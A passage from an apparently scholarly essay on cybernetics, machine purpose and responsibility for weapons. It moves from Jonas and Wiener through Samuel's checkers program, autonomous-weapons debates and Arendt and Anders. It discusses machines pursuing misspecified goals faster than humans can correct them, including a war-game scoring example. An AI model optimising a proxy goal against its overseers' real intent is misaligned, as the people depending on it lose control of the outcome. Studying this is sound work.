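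The detail about walking away is more helpful. The pilot on the quay may still want the ship sunk. He may look for a boat, persuade a friend to go in his place, or lie awake because he failed. The guidance unit also seems to carry something away with it, since a technician could unbolt it and fit it to a second torpedo, which would then home on noise. But on the workbench the unit does nothing until someone connects it to a rudder. This is a real difference between the pilot and the Mk 24, but it is a difference in behaviour, which a cybernetician can accept. An engineer might build a machine that stores its target and tries another method when the first fails. The pilot case therefore counts much more against simple homing devices than against machines in general.

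Jonas had another reason for thinking that a pilot's purpose is more than a feedback loop. If asked why he moved the lever to the left, the pilot can answer that the ship is on the left. He is steering for the ship because he means to sink it, and he means to sink it because he has his orders. If asked why he obeys, he may speak of duty, fear or honour. Feedback accounts well for the first answer, since it explains how steering keeps to a course that someone has already chosen, but it does not explain why the pilot cares about his duty. Jonas called the points where such questions end our "ultimate concerns".

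The same questions about the Mk 24 torpedo lead almost at once to answers about people. The rudder moved left because the noise was on the left. The torpedo followed noise because engineers built it to, and they did so because their government wanted U-boats sunk.

These questions are a good way to find out whom a weapon serves, but they do not quite prove that the weapon has no purpose. If someone keeps asking them about the pilot, the answers also reach causes outside him. Perhaps he feels fear because fearful ancestors lived longer, and cares about honour because a naval college taught him to. Few people would conclude that his fear belongs to evolution or his honour to the college. A goal can evidently come from outside and still be a person's own, so the fact that an engineer put a goal into a machine is not enough to show that the machine has no goal of its own. Jonas still had to explain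 what makes the pilot's fear his own.

He did allow one case in which the cybernetic description suits a human being. A commander who sends the pilot out may care only that the pilot steers as ordered, and can ignore his intentions. The commander then treats him as a robot, a word that comes from the Czech for forced labour. Nahas adds that the commander's own purpose remains unexplained, so the same questions apply to him.

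The remark about the commander is a stronger argument than Jonas's appeal to common sense, because it explains why a description might fit both a man and a machine. A pilot whose commander treats him as a robot is still afraid, or proud, or thinking of home. The commander's description of him is accurate but leaves all of this out. So Jonas could agree with Rosenblueth and Wiener that their analysis of the pursuing car would be much the same whether a person or a machine was steering, and object to the analysis for that reason.

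He also thought that the cyberneticians' argument depended partly on its vocabulary. He called cybernetic terms "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical", because they made it easy to pass from the artefact to its maker and back. It is hard to show that the ambiguity was intentional, but some people inside the movement had a similar worry. At the seventh of the Macy conferences, the meetings where the cyberneticians worked out their ideas, the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had begun in an "as if" spirit and had then started to talk in terms of "is". Saying that a torpedo behaves as if it wanted to reach the ship is harmless, and may be useful to an engineer. The dispute was about whether anything justifies dropping the "as if".

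### Only beings with needs have goals

Jonas believed that cybernetics left out concern. An animal acts on what it senses because something matters to it. Two dogs with equally good legs may smell the same piece of meat, but only the hungry one gets up, because it needs the meat.

Jonas traced need to metabolism. A living thing has to keep taking in matter and energy and getting rid of waste, or it stops existing. It is partly independent of its surroundings, because it remains the same organism while its material changes, but it also depends on them, because the exchange can never stop. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". In 1968 he wrote that "'to be' is the organism's intrinsic goal", because a living thing continues only by acting to keep itself going. A torpedo can lie in a store for a year with nothing happening inside it and still be a torpedo, while a sailor without food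 would die within weeks.

Jonas concludes that only beings with needs have goals. On his view, when people say that anything else has a goal, they mean the goal of a being with needs who made it or uses it. On Nahas's account of what it means to serve a purpose, to state a thing's function is to explain why it takes part in an agent's activity and so contributes to that agent's goal. The Mk 24 had the function of sinking submarines because its users wanted submarines sunk and dropped it for that reason, but when one chased *Biter*, it contributed to nobody's goal.

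A manned torpedo is an awkward example for this theory. A pilot who stays aboard until it hits the ship will probably die, so his duty or honour can hardly be a means of keeping himself alive. Jonas could plausibly reply that only a being with something to lose can sacrifice it. But then need makes purposes possible, while the purposes themselves may be about something else. Metabolism does not explain much of how a creature that feels hunger comes to care about honour.

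### Whether a machine could have needs

Sachs separates two claims that Jonas makes. The first is that feedback is not enough for a thing to have a purpose. The second is that no scientific account of mechanisms could ever be enough, so people's only reason for believing in purposes in nature is their own experience of being alive.

In support of the second claim, Jonas imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else. He thought this observer would see matter streaming in and out of a region of space, with no reason to regard any of it as one continuing animal. Humans recognise animals as individuals, he argued, because humans are living bodies themselves. "Life can only be known by life," he wrote. He knew that scientists would regard this reasoning as a kind of treason. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, whose criticism Sachs reports, call it an "antiscientific anthropomorphism",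 because it extends what people know about themselves to everything that lives.

Jonas may well be right about how people come to understand need, since someone who had never been thirsty or hungry might not grasp the idea. But people who learn about thirst by being thirsty can later find out what happens in the blood, so knowledge from experience does not exclude scientific knowledge. The argument is also a poor basis for the firm answer Jonas wanted about machines. If people recognise need by its likeness to their own, they may be unable to recognise it in something built very differently, which is a reason to be unsure whether such a machine has needs.

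Cyberneticians continued to defend their position. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Ernst von Glasersfeld argues that one part of the old idea of a final cause is scientifically sound and fits the feedback loop. Even if he is right about how a goal can guide behaviour, that does not answer Jonas's complaint, which was about whose goal it is.

Sachs accepts the first of Jonas's claims and rejects the second. He thinks a different kind of loop can account for need, and he takes it from the "organisational approach" of the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio and their colleagues. Their central idea is the constraint, a structure that limits how a process can go. A cell's membrane is a constraint because it keeps certain molecules in and others out. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other constraint and makes at least one other possible. For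 example, the membrane holds together the chemistry that repairs it. Moreno and Mossio call this arrangement closure. An organism must also be open to its surroundings to draw in the energy and material that keep the arrangement going. Sachs identifies the closure with the freedom in Jonas's "needful freedom" and the openness with the need.

A candle flame shows why it is not enough for something to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and keeps the flame burning, but the flame does nothing to obtain more wax or wick. A living cell helps maintain some of the conditions it depends on by finding energy, removing poisons and keeping its boundary intact. The next table applies this test to a few cases, the last imaginary.

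| | Corrects errors by feedback | Helps to keep itself going | Makes and maintains the parts it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 24 torpedo | Yes | No | No |
| Candle flame | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that returns to its charger | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that rebuilds all its own parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The recharging robot is the case most likely to mislead, because its owner may naturally say that it needs to charge. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low needs charge in order to clean, much as a knife needs an edge in order to cut, and the owner is the one who cares about the cleaning. If the robot gets stuck on the way, it sits undamaged and carries on when somebody plugs it in. The same goes for an armed robot that withdraws to recharge or takes cover to protect its cameras. Its designers have added another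 quantity for it to keep steady. If feedback on the target's position gives a weapon no purpose of its own, it is not obvious why feedback on the battery should.

A machine that really rebuilt itself would be a much harder case for Jonas. It would decay if it stopped working, and its activity would produce the parts that made the activity possible. The organisational conditions do not require carbon, birth or evolution, so they do not exclude such a machine. Sachs says that organisms have this kind of structure and machines lack it. Torpedoes do lack it, but he gives no argument that everything people could build must lack it too. He also concedes that it is not entirely clear why extra constraints should turn a merely self-organising thing into a self-determining one.

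Jonas attributed purpose to all living things, even bacteria, which most people doubt feel anything. This is a problem for anyone who objects that the self-rebuilding machine has no needs because it feels nothing. If a bacterium can have needs without feelings, it is hard to see why the machine could not. If needs do require feelings, then metabolism is not enough for purpose, and Jonas drew the line between organisms and machines in the wrong place. He has a good case that a homing torpedo has no purpose of its own, but not that no machine ever could.

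### What would follow for moral action

If Jonas is right about torpedoes, a torpedo does not intend to kill or spare sailors, whether it hits or misses, and only the people who use it can be cruel or merciful. Such a weapon might do everything a conscientious soldier would do in its place, but it could not do so for the right reasons, because it would have no reasons of its own.

We can infer little from this about how well such a weapon would behave. A lock keeps burglars out without wanting anything, and it may do so more reliably than a sleepy guard. Whether a machine without purposes can follow the rules of war depends on what it can detect and how it responds.

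The argument also does not identify somebody to blame for each death. Jonas's questions lead from the weapon to people, but not always to someone who wanted the result. Everyone in the chain behind the Mk 24 had a purpose, but none of them meant to attack *Biter*. The designers had tried to protect surface ships from the weapon, and the aircrews wanted to hit submarines.

Having needs would not make a weapon a moral agent. Bacteria have needs, and nobody holds them responsible for an infection. But a weapon's needs might matter in another way. In his later work, Jonas based ethics on the idea that nature itself contains purposes. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes how he took the testimony of human inner experience seriously and went on to restore objective value to nature, life and mind. If a machine had purposes in the same sense as living things,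 this ethics would give people some reason to care what happened to it, and they would have to ask whether firing a torpedo wronged it.

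## Wiener's view that the people who build and use the machine stay answerable

Wiener thought that a homing torpedo had a purpose, but he did not treat this as a reason to blame it. When he wrote about weapons after the war, he asked what people were doing when they designed such a machine, handed over the plans or switched it on. People have to answer for those acts whether or not the machine has a purpose of its own, so he could leave his dispute with Taylor unsettled.

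### The refusal of 1947

Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, turned down a request from a research scientist at a large aircraft company. The scientist was working on guided missiles and wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. The *Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's reply.

Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener believed they could no longer do so without thinking after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thought that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a new weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. He wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

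Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the missile, since the government owned the paper and the company could apply to it for a copy. He called his refusal a formal protest and welcomed the chance to raise the issue in public. Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use in *Pure Science*, a column in the American Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, and added that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than he did but reasoned more consistently.

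Fenwick was right if the letter is judged by how many missiles it prevented, but Wiener was deciding what he himself would be doing if he sent the paper. A shopkeeper is right to refuse to sell a gun to a man who says he will shoot his neighbour, even if the man can buy one elsewhere.

Wiener misjudged guided missiles. He wrote that they could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and could not protect civilians at home. His own war work was meant to help guns shoot down bombers, and armies later gave much of that job to guided missiles. His mistake does not refute the principle that scientists share responsibility for the likely uses of their work, but it shows how badly even an expert can misjudge those uses.

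Wiener also cancelled a talk that January at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it, according to Strand in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. He went on to refuse all Defense Department grants. *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement*, in Technology and Society, cites the historian Ronald Kline's view that these refusals lost him recognition, since American cybernetics was based in two laboratories that the military funded. In his 1956 autobiography Wiener wrote that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at no great immediate risk to themselves. He had decided to go from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity.

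### Machines that outplay their makers

In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief comforted people because it seemed to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

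His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). Arthur Samuel of IBM had written it. The program gave each legal move a score by weighing up things like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. Wiener gave an example of two possible weightings in *God and Golem, Inc.* One weighted command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2, and the other in the ratio 9:4:4. Suppose that move A rates 3, 1 and 0 on these measures and move B rates 2 on each of them. Then

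with 10:3:2, A scores 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 and B scores 20 + 6 + 4 = 30

with 9:4:4, A scores 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 and B scores 18 + 8 + 8 = 34

A machine that always used the first weighting would play A every time in this position, and an opponent who found the weakness could keep exploiting it. A learning machine goes through its record of past games between games and looks for the weighting that best fits the ones it won. If it switches from the first weighting to the second as a result, it will start to play B, although nobody told it to.

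After ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer fully control them. He meant that a programmer can know every instruction in the program and still not know what it will do, since a programmer who could foresee all its habits could easily beat it.

He then argued that even if people can eventually work out how a fast machine reached a decision, it may have finished the job by then. Wiener compared this with a driver who sees a wall too late to brake, and with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their own bodies. Similarly, someone supervising a very fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

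This applies the feedback theory of 1943 to a loop that includes a person. A supervisor's correction is useless if it comes too late, just as a rudder is useless if it responds after the torpedo has passed the ship.

If people cannot correct the machine once it has started, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave it beforehand. Wiener warned that this must be the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident.

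Wiener's example from industry was a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is hard to believe, since the owner would surely notice the surplus bottles at some point, but it helps to show that the danger requires a machine that both has the wrong goal and acts before anyone notices. People can stop a slow machine, and they have no need to stop one with the right goal. Wiener thought this danger was most likely to arise in nuclear war.

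### Winning the war game and losing the country

Wiener expected governments to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and he thought simpler automatic devices were probably in use already. A machine could not learn this job from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably kill everyone, and the weapons would keep changing. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning.

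Suppose a game awards 10 points for each enemy missile base destroyed and subtracts 1 point for each base lost. If the machine strikes first, it destroys nine enemy bases, but its own side loses four bases and sixty cities. If it holds fire, nothing changes and it scores 0. The next table uses these invented figures to show how the machine's choice depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Score for striking first | What the machine learns |
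|---|---|---|
| Only bases count | 90 − 4 = 86 | Strike first |
| Each of its own cities lost costs 1 point | 86 − 60 = 26 | Strike first |
| Each of its own cities lost costs 2 points | 86 − 120 = −34 | Hold fire |
| Each city costs 2 points, but the game assumes that only 20 would be lost | 86 − 40 = 46 | Strike first |

The machine works correctly in every row. Under the first rule, it wins on points but loses the country. Wiener warned of this in 1964, writing that such a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. The second row shows that the programmers must also decide how many points a city is worth. Here they have made ten cities equal to one enemy base.

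The last row illustrates a further worry in *God and Golem, Inc.* Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had atomic weapons, so any figure for the losses was guesswork. Wiener thought many people had reasons to prefer a low guess. If nuclear war made no sense, the armed forces would lose much of their purpose, and the missile companies would lose a market that was ideal because customers can use each missile only once.

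If a general saw a computer recommend the loss of sixty cities before anything happened, the general would probably throw out the rules. Wiener's example is therefore a much better argument against connecting the machine to the missiles than against using it for advice. But even a machine that only gives advice might mislead the general if its display showed the points and left out the cities.

Engineers in the early 1960s placed a lot of hope in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail in a harmless way. For example, a pump may be designed to empty itself instead of bursting. Wiener thought such devices useful against a danger people already understood but nearly useless against one they had not recognised. They would not help with the war game, where the machine does not fail at all.

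### The slave who must be clever and obedient

Wiener compared the problem to slavery. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but said that it also contradicts itself, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, with the Roman ending up doing what the philosopher wanted. Wiener made the same point at a philosophy conference in New York. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that he said there that complex programming raised questions of a "quasi-moral and a quasi-human nature".

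The comparison can be read in two ways. The first requires a machine with wishes. The philosopher had wishes of his own, and if he dominated his master, he presumably did so to get what he wanted. Wiener gives no reason to think the checkers program had any wishes. Programs now beat every human chess player, and nobody thinks they have become less obedient.

On the other reading, the Roman cannot judge the advice. He bought a philosopher for help with things he did not understand. If he overrules the philosopher whenever they disagree, he wastes the philosopher's intelligence, and if he never does, the philosopher is in charge. This could happen even if the philosopher had no ambitions and sincerely wanted to serve. It could happen just as easily to a commander who has ten seconds to decide and whose computer is usually right about incoming missiles.

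Neither reading shows that intelligence and obedience can never be combined. Patients take advice from doctors who know far more than they do, but they can still refuse an operation or get a second opinion, and they usually have time to think. Wiener wrote only of complete intelligence and complete subservience, so his argument allows for compromises like this one. It suggests that the compromise gets harder as decisions get faster and the gap in knowledge grows.

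### Handing the blame to a device

In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener also explained why people might want to give such decisions to machines. He described a type of engineer and manager, whom he called the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with people because they are unreliable and unpredictable. Gadget worshipers choose meek subordinates, and are delighted to find that a machine is fast and even more compliant, never objecting to an order or giving them a questioning look.

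He suspected that people had a second motive, the wish to avoid personal responsibility for a terrible decision by placing it elsewhere, though he admitted this was harder to establish in any particular case. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat, and officers mix blank cartridges with the live ones they give a firing squad. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, pleaded at his trial that he had been following his superiors' orders. Wiener was sure that the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience similarly. A machine is especially convenient for this because nobody fully understands it and everyone presumes it is objective.

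In all these cases somebody chose the arrangement. The sailors draw lots only after deciding to kill one of their number. Because of the blanks, no soldier is sure whether he fired a fatal shot, but each knows he joined a firing squad. So officials who let a machine decide whether to launch have already agreed to a launch on the machine's terms. This is the best reason to accept Wiener's view that responsibility stays with people, although he relied more on the examples than on explicit argument.

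A person can rely on a machine without evading responsibility. A pilot in cloud who trusts an altimeter is acting responsibly, and if the altimeter is faulty, people will blame the manufacturer or nobody. Wiener did not say how to distinguish this pilot from the official with the button. Later philosophers have argued over whether some machines could leave a "responsibility gap", in which no person can fairly be held responsible.

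Wiener did not want people to give up automatic machines. He said he would hate to ride in the first car with automatic steering unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. For translation, he proposed that a machine offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert choose among them, correcting the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. He thought medical diagnosis needed a similar partnership. But such a partnership needs an expert, and he pointed out that no one is an expert in nuclear war. An officer beside the launch computer can refuse to launch, but neither the officer's judgment nor the computer's program is based on experience of nuclear war.

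### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, objecting to Wiener's use of his checkers program. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

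Samuel (1962) kept to this position in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his reasons to *Fortune* magazine, and Burck (1964) reported them at length in *Will the computer outwit man?*. Samuel said that his program beat him because its perfect memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. To do that, people would need a still greater understanding, which would keep them superior to the machines.

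Samuel and Wiener agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Everything the checkers program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played, so in one sense it produced nothing that hadn't been put into it. Wiener accepted this in 1964. But knowing a set of rules doesn't mean seeing everything that follows from them. Samuel lost to his program even though he had written every rule it used for learning, and nobody can see Euclid's theorems just by reading the short list of assumptions they follow from.

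This also answers Samuel's claim that we must choose between magic and a mechanical human will. A long calculation can surprise the person who set it up without any magic, and the surprise is not evidence about free will. Some of Samuel's colleagues were happy to accept a mechanical will anyway. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, thought a human being was no more and no less determinate than a computer.

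Saying that machines have no will also doesn't solve the problem of the war game. In Samuel's terms, winning on points is the programmer's intention, and striking first is a subsidiary intention that the machine derives from it. The trouble comes from this derivation, which can be free of errors. A machine with a will might have reconsidered because of what would happen to the cities.

Samuel had reason to complain about Wiener's language. The comparison with slaves and the references to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would rule over people, made it easy to think that Wiener was forecasting a revolt. Newspapers presented him as a better-educated Butler, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. The evidence from checkers was also less dramatic than it sounded. Wiener reported that Samuel was no expert at the game and could beat the machine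 again after some instruction and practice. By 1964, however, Burck says the machine was beating him consistently.

Samuel's prediction that people could build cleverer machines only by understanding intelligence better has not held up well. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently, and put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Engineers have since trained large networks on examples to produce very capable systems whose workings they cannot explain in detail. This is much closer to Wiener's warning that people may not understand their machines until long after they need to.

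There was hardly any disagreement about responsibility. If a machine's intentions are the programmer's, then the programmer must answer for them, which is what Wiener wanted. In draft comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) still complained of his "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and said that his followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet Samuel also quoted there, with approval, Wiener's earlier opinion that the danger of machines was "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a danger the war game illustrates.

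David Johnson and Arthur Kobler continued a version of the argument in an article in *Science*, which Burck describes. They worried that computers encouraged people to "escape from responsibility", and that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck thought this one-sided. He argued that competitors would soon punish a business that left its judgement to a machine, and that the existence of such warnings suggested people would listen to them. His point about business is reasonable, because a company can lose some money on a bad decision and learn from it, but a government that let a computer start a nuclear war would not get a second chance.

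### From Wiener to autonomous weapons

Cordeschi and Tamburrini took up Wiener's argument in *Intelligent machines and warfare*, focusing on the limits of what a machine can learn from examples.

Many different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose engineers train a system on a thousand photographs to tell tanks from lorries, and all the tanks are standing in snow. "Tanks have tracks" and "tanks stand in snow" fit the photographs equally well. If the system has learned the second rule, it will pass every test that uses similar photographs but miss the tanks in spring. The engineers can add pictures of tanks in sand and mud, but they can never be sure they have excluded every wrong rule.

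Cordeschi and Tamburrini also discuss *ceteris paribus* conditions, from the Latin for "other things being equal". A description of how an adaptive machine behaves holds only if nothing else interferes. Miessner's electric dog follows a lamp, as long as nobody lights a second lamp or puts up a mirror. Nobody can list all these conditions in advance. This is a bigger problem in war than in most other activities, because the enemy is looking for the conditions that the designers forgot.

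Testing can fail to reveal a serious error rate. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be 1 per cent, since a weapon with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, ten thousand attacks would include about a hundred mistakes. Even this calculation assumes that conditions in battle resemble those in the tests.

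Cordeschi returned to the subject in 2013. According to Asaro (2016), in *Roberto Cordeschi on cybernetics and autonomous weapons*, he developed Wiener's arguments about unreliable machines and extended them to collaboration between people and machines, which he considered unreliable in itself. This is a problem for Wiener's handle in the car. A person who can overrule a weapon may stop it from making a mistake, but may also overrule it when it is right, or approve whatever it suggests because it has usually been right. Removing the person prevents those errors, but then nobody is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

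*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, rather than reliable in general. This makes the problem more manageable. The Mk 24 torpedo, for example, could not distinguish an enemy submarine from a friendly one, so it was fairly safe where no Allied submarine was submerged nearby and dangerous where one was. Its safety therefore depended on the aircrew, which fits Wiener's view of where to look for responsibility, but it also means that unreliability alone is a weak argument for banning a whole class of weapons.

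Cordeschi did not support the ban on autonomous weapons that Asaro and other academics had called for. He considered whether the precautionary principle could justify it. In its strong form, this principle forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Cordeschi found shortcomings in applying the principle to these weapons and concluded that a ban was impracticable. A well-known problem with the strong form is that it can also count against the ban. If a more accurate weapon might spare some civilians, nobody can show that doing without it is safe either. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to check, since a remotely operated weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

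Asaro published his reply after Cordeschi's death and regretted never having had the chance to persuade him. He criticised the assumptions Wiener and the other early cyberneticians had made about purpose and knowledge, and started instead from second-order cybernetics, a later movement that treats the observer as part of the system under study. The 1943 paper had described the torpedo without reference to an observer, although somebody had to decide what counted as its goal. Likewise, somebody has to decide what counts as a target, a mistake or an acceptable error rate, and those people respond to the weapons they have and to what other governments are doing.

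Asaro used this approach to argue that a ban would have practical value. His argument makes Cordeschi's objection less decisive, because a ban that inspectors could not fully enforce might still change which weapons companies develop, what officers train with and what governments are willing to admit. The treaty against chemical weapons has worked partly in this way. Some governments have broken it, but most have destroyed their stocks, and those that use such weapons usually deny it. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise, because armies expect them to be far more useful than poison gas and a government that cheats could gain much more.

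## The argument that a soldier can refuse and a machine cannot

The gadget worshipers Wiener described liked machines partly because machines never object to an order. That preference has political consequences in an army, because a ruler who wants to put down a revolt needs thousands of people to fire rifles, drive lorries and guard prisoners, and some may refuse. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. A ruler whose weapons needed no soldiers would not face the risk of mutiny.

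The argument depends on whether soldiers refuse orders often enough to restrain their commanders and whether anyone could build a machine that did the same, regardless of whether the machine feels anything.

### Obedient robots in Soviet propaganda

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, on its cover, dressed as a naval officer, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" That May, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, mocked the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers with obedient robots. In this dream, robots would also replace soldiers, who could choose not to fight for the bourgeoisie. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and took what he knew from that issue of *Time*, possibly in large part from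 the cover.

His charge still made good sense for a Marxist. Workers in uniform had helped to bring down the tsar, and any capitalist government that fought with conscripts ran a similar risk.

Later attacks dealt more with workers than with soldiers. *Кому служит кибернетика* (1953), or "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", appeared in the leading Soviet philosophy journal over the signature "Materialist". Materialist claimed that only robots suited the imperialists, who were frightened of the labour movement and longed for factories without strikes or uprisings. He also ridiculed the idea that computers think, since people had designed them down to the last screw and they could work only as people had set them. The second claim supports the first, because owners who feared strikes would want machines that did only what they were set to do.

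Materialist also criticized Western writers who called the atomic bomb a "world dictator" that people were powerless to resist, arguing that such talk relieved the capitalists of responsibility for their wars. Wiener made a very similar criticism of officials who use machines to avoid responsibility, though Materialist treated him as an enemy.

Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill, and the campaign had little to do with protecting anyone from robots. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes scholars under instructions to "criticize and destroy" Western science. They called cybernetics "reactionary" because it would replace class-conscious workers, and "imperialistic" because it helped Western armies build automatic weapons. Burda, in *How Cybernetics Ceased to Be a Pseudoscience*, argues that there were hardly any Soviet cyberneticists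 and that the articles helped to maintain fear and obedience. If so, articles that accused capitalists of wanting obedient robots helped to make Soviet citizens obey. Historians still disagree about who was behind the campaign, and Крушанов (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, questions the common view that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field.

Meanwhile, the Soviet government was secretly building military computers. In the same month as the *Time* cover, it set two teams competing to produce a large, fast machine. Seven copies of the winner, Strela, were built and used to help design the hydrogen bomb and simulate nuclear strikes. One of the first tasks of a Moscow computing institute founded in 1948 was the automatic control of long-range missiles. Its engineers avoided words that might arouse suspicion, writing "storage" where Americans wrote "memory".

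After Stalin's death in 1953, the scientists could defend cybernetics openly. It was rehabilitated in 1955, and in 1961 the Communist Party's programme called it crucial to building communism. Newspapers now called computers "machines of communism". The engineer Mikhail Kartsev said in 1954 that he was more interested in wider uses of computers than in military ones but, as Gerovitch recounts, he spent the rest of his career on military machines, including a supercomputer for an early-warning system.

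None of this answered Agapov's point about soldiers. The Soviet authorities dropped that point when they wanted the machines themselves, but it applies to any government with an army, including one that claims to rule for the workers.

### Arendt's exception

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt made this argument in *On Violence* (1970). By "power" she meant what people can do when they act together, and by "violence" the use of instruments such as weapons. Large-scale violence needs power, because somebody has to use the weapons. Even a dictator who rules by torture depends on secret police and informers, and rifles are useless to a general whose soldiers have stopped obeying. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would remove the human factor and might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

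Her conclusion, which she drew from her own theory of power, is stronger than Agapov's version because it covers every kind of regime. But the man with the button is an extreme case. Robots need fuel, spare parts, software and repairs, so a ruler who replaced an army with robots would still depend on technicians, who can also refuse. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers, though, and the ruler could pay them well and keep them away from the people the robots killed. A mechanic who changes a robot's battery may not know what it did the day before. Robots would therefore make a ruler less dependent on other people's cooperation long before they made that cooperation unnecessary.

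### MacArthur and the electric brain

Arendt's first husband, the philosopher Günther Anders, had also written about war computers. He had fled Germany after the Reichstag fire, spent fourteen years in the United States and then settled in Vienna, where, as Against the Current (2026) recounts, he became known as an opponent of nuclear weapons. In his 1956 essay *Über prometheische Scham*, about the shame people feel beside the machines they have made, he told a story about General Douglas MacArthur. During the Korean War, MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war. His superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain".

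In Anders's telling, the computer received economic data about the United States and the enemy. The data included only what could be expressed in numbers, so dead people and ruined countries could count only as profits or losses. Nobody asked the computer whether the war would be just. After a few seconds it classed the war as a losing deal, and MacArthur had to give way.

Anders treated all this as common knowledge, and Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* still retells it without questioning whether it happened. In the documented history, MacArthur publicly criticised the policy of limited war in Korea, which he considered appeasement, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951, as Simpson (1966) records in *The Decision to Dismiss General MacArthur*. Truman consulted his senior advisers first, and no computer plays a part in the standard accounts of the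 dismissal. The oddest detail in Anders's story is partly true, because MacArthur did become chairman of Remington Rand, which made office machines and also sold computers. Anders imagined that MacArthur took the job to get revenge on machines, though he admitted that this might be "Philosophy Fiction".

So the story cannot support Anders's claim that humanity had just degraded itself in this way for the first time. It is still useful as an imaginary case, and it is awkward for anyone who expects mercy from people and obedience from machines, because the man wants to risk a world war and the machine's answer prevents it. Anders called the veto a great piece of luck, perhaps for all humanity, but still thought the procedure a disaster. People had agreed beforehand to accept whatever answer the machine gave, so the same procedure would have approved the war if the figures had shown a profit.

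Someone living in a city that MacArthur's plan put at risk might reasonably prefer the computer. Anders's answer is that a veto based on cost protects people only while killing them is expensive. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners because it is murder will refuse even when shooting them costs little.

Anders also said that whoever transfers another person's responsibility to a device transfers their own too. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes his description of machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by, washing their hands in innocence. Wiener had much the same suspicion.

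### The war computers of *Limbo*

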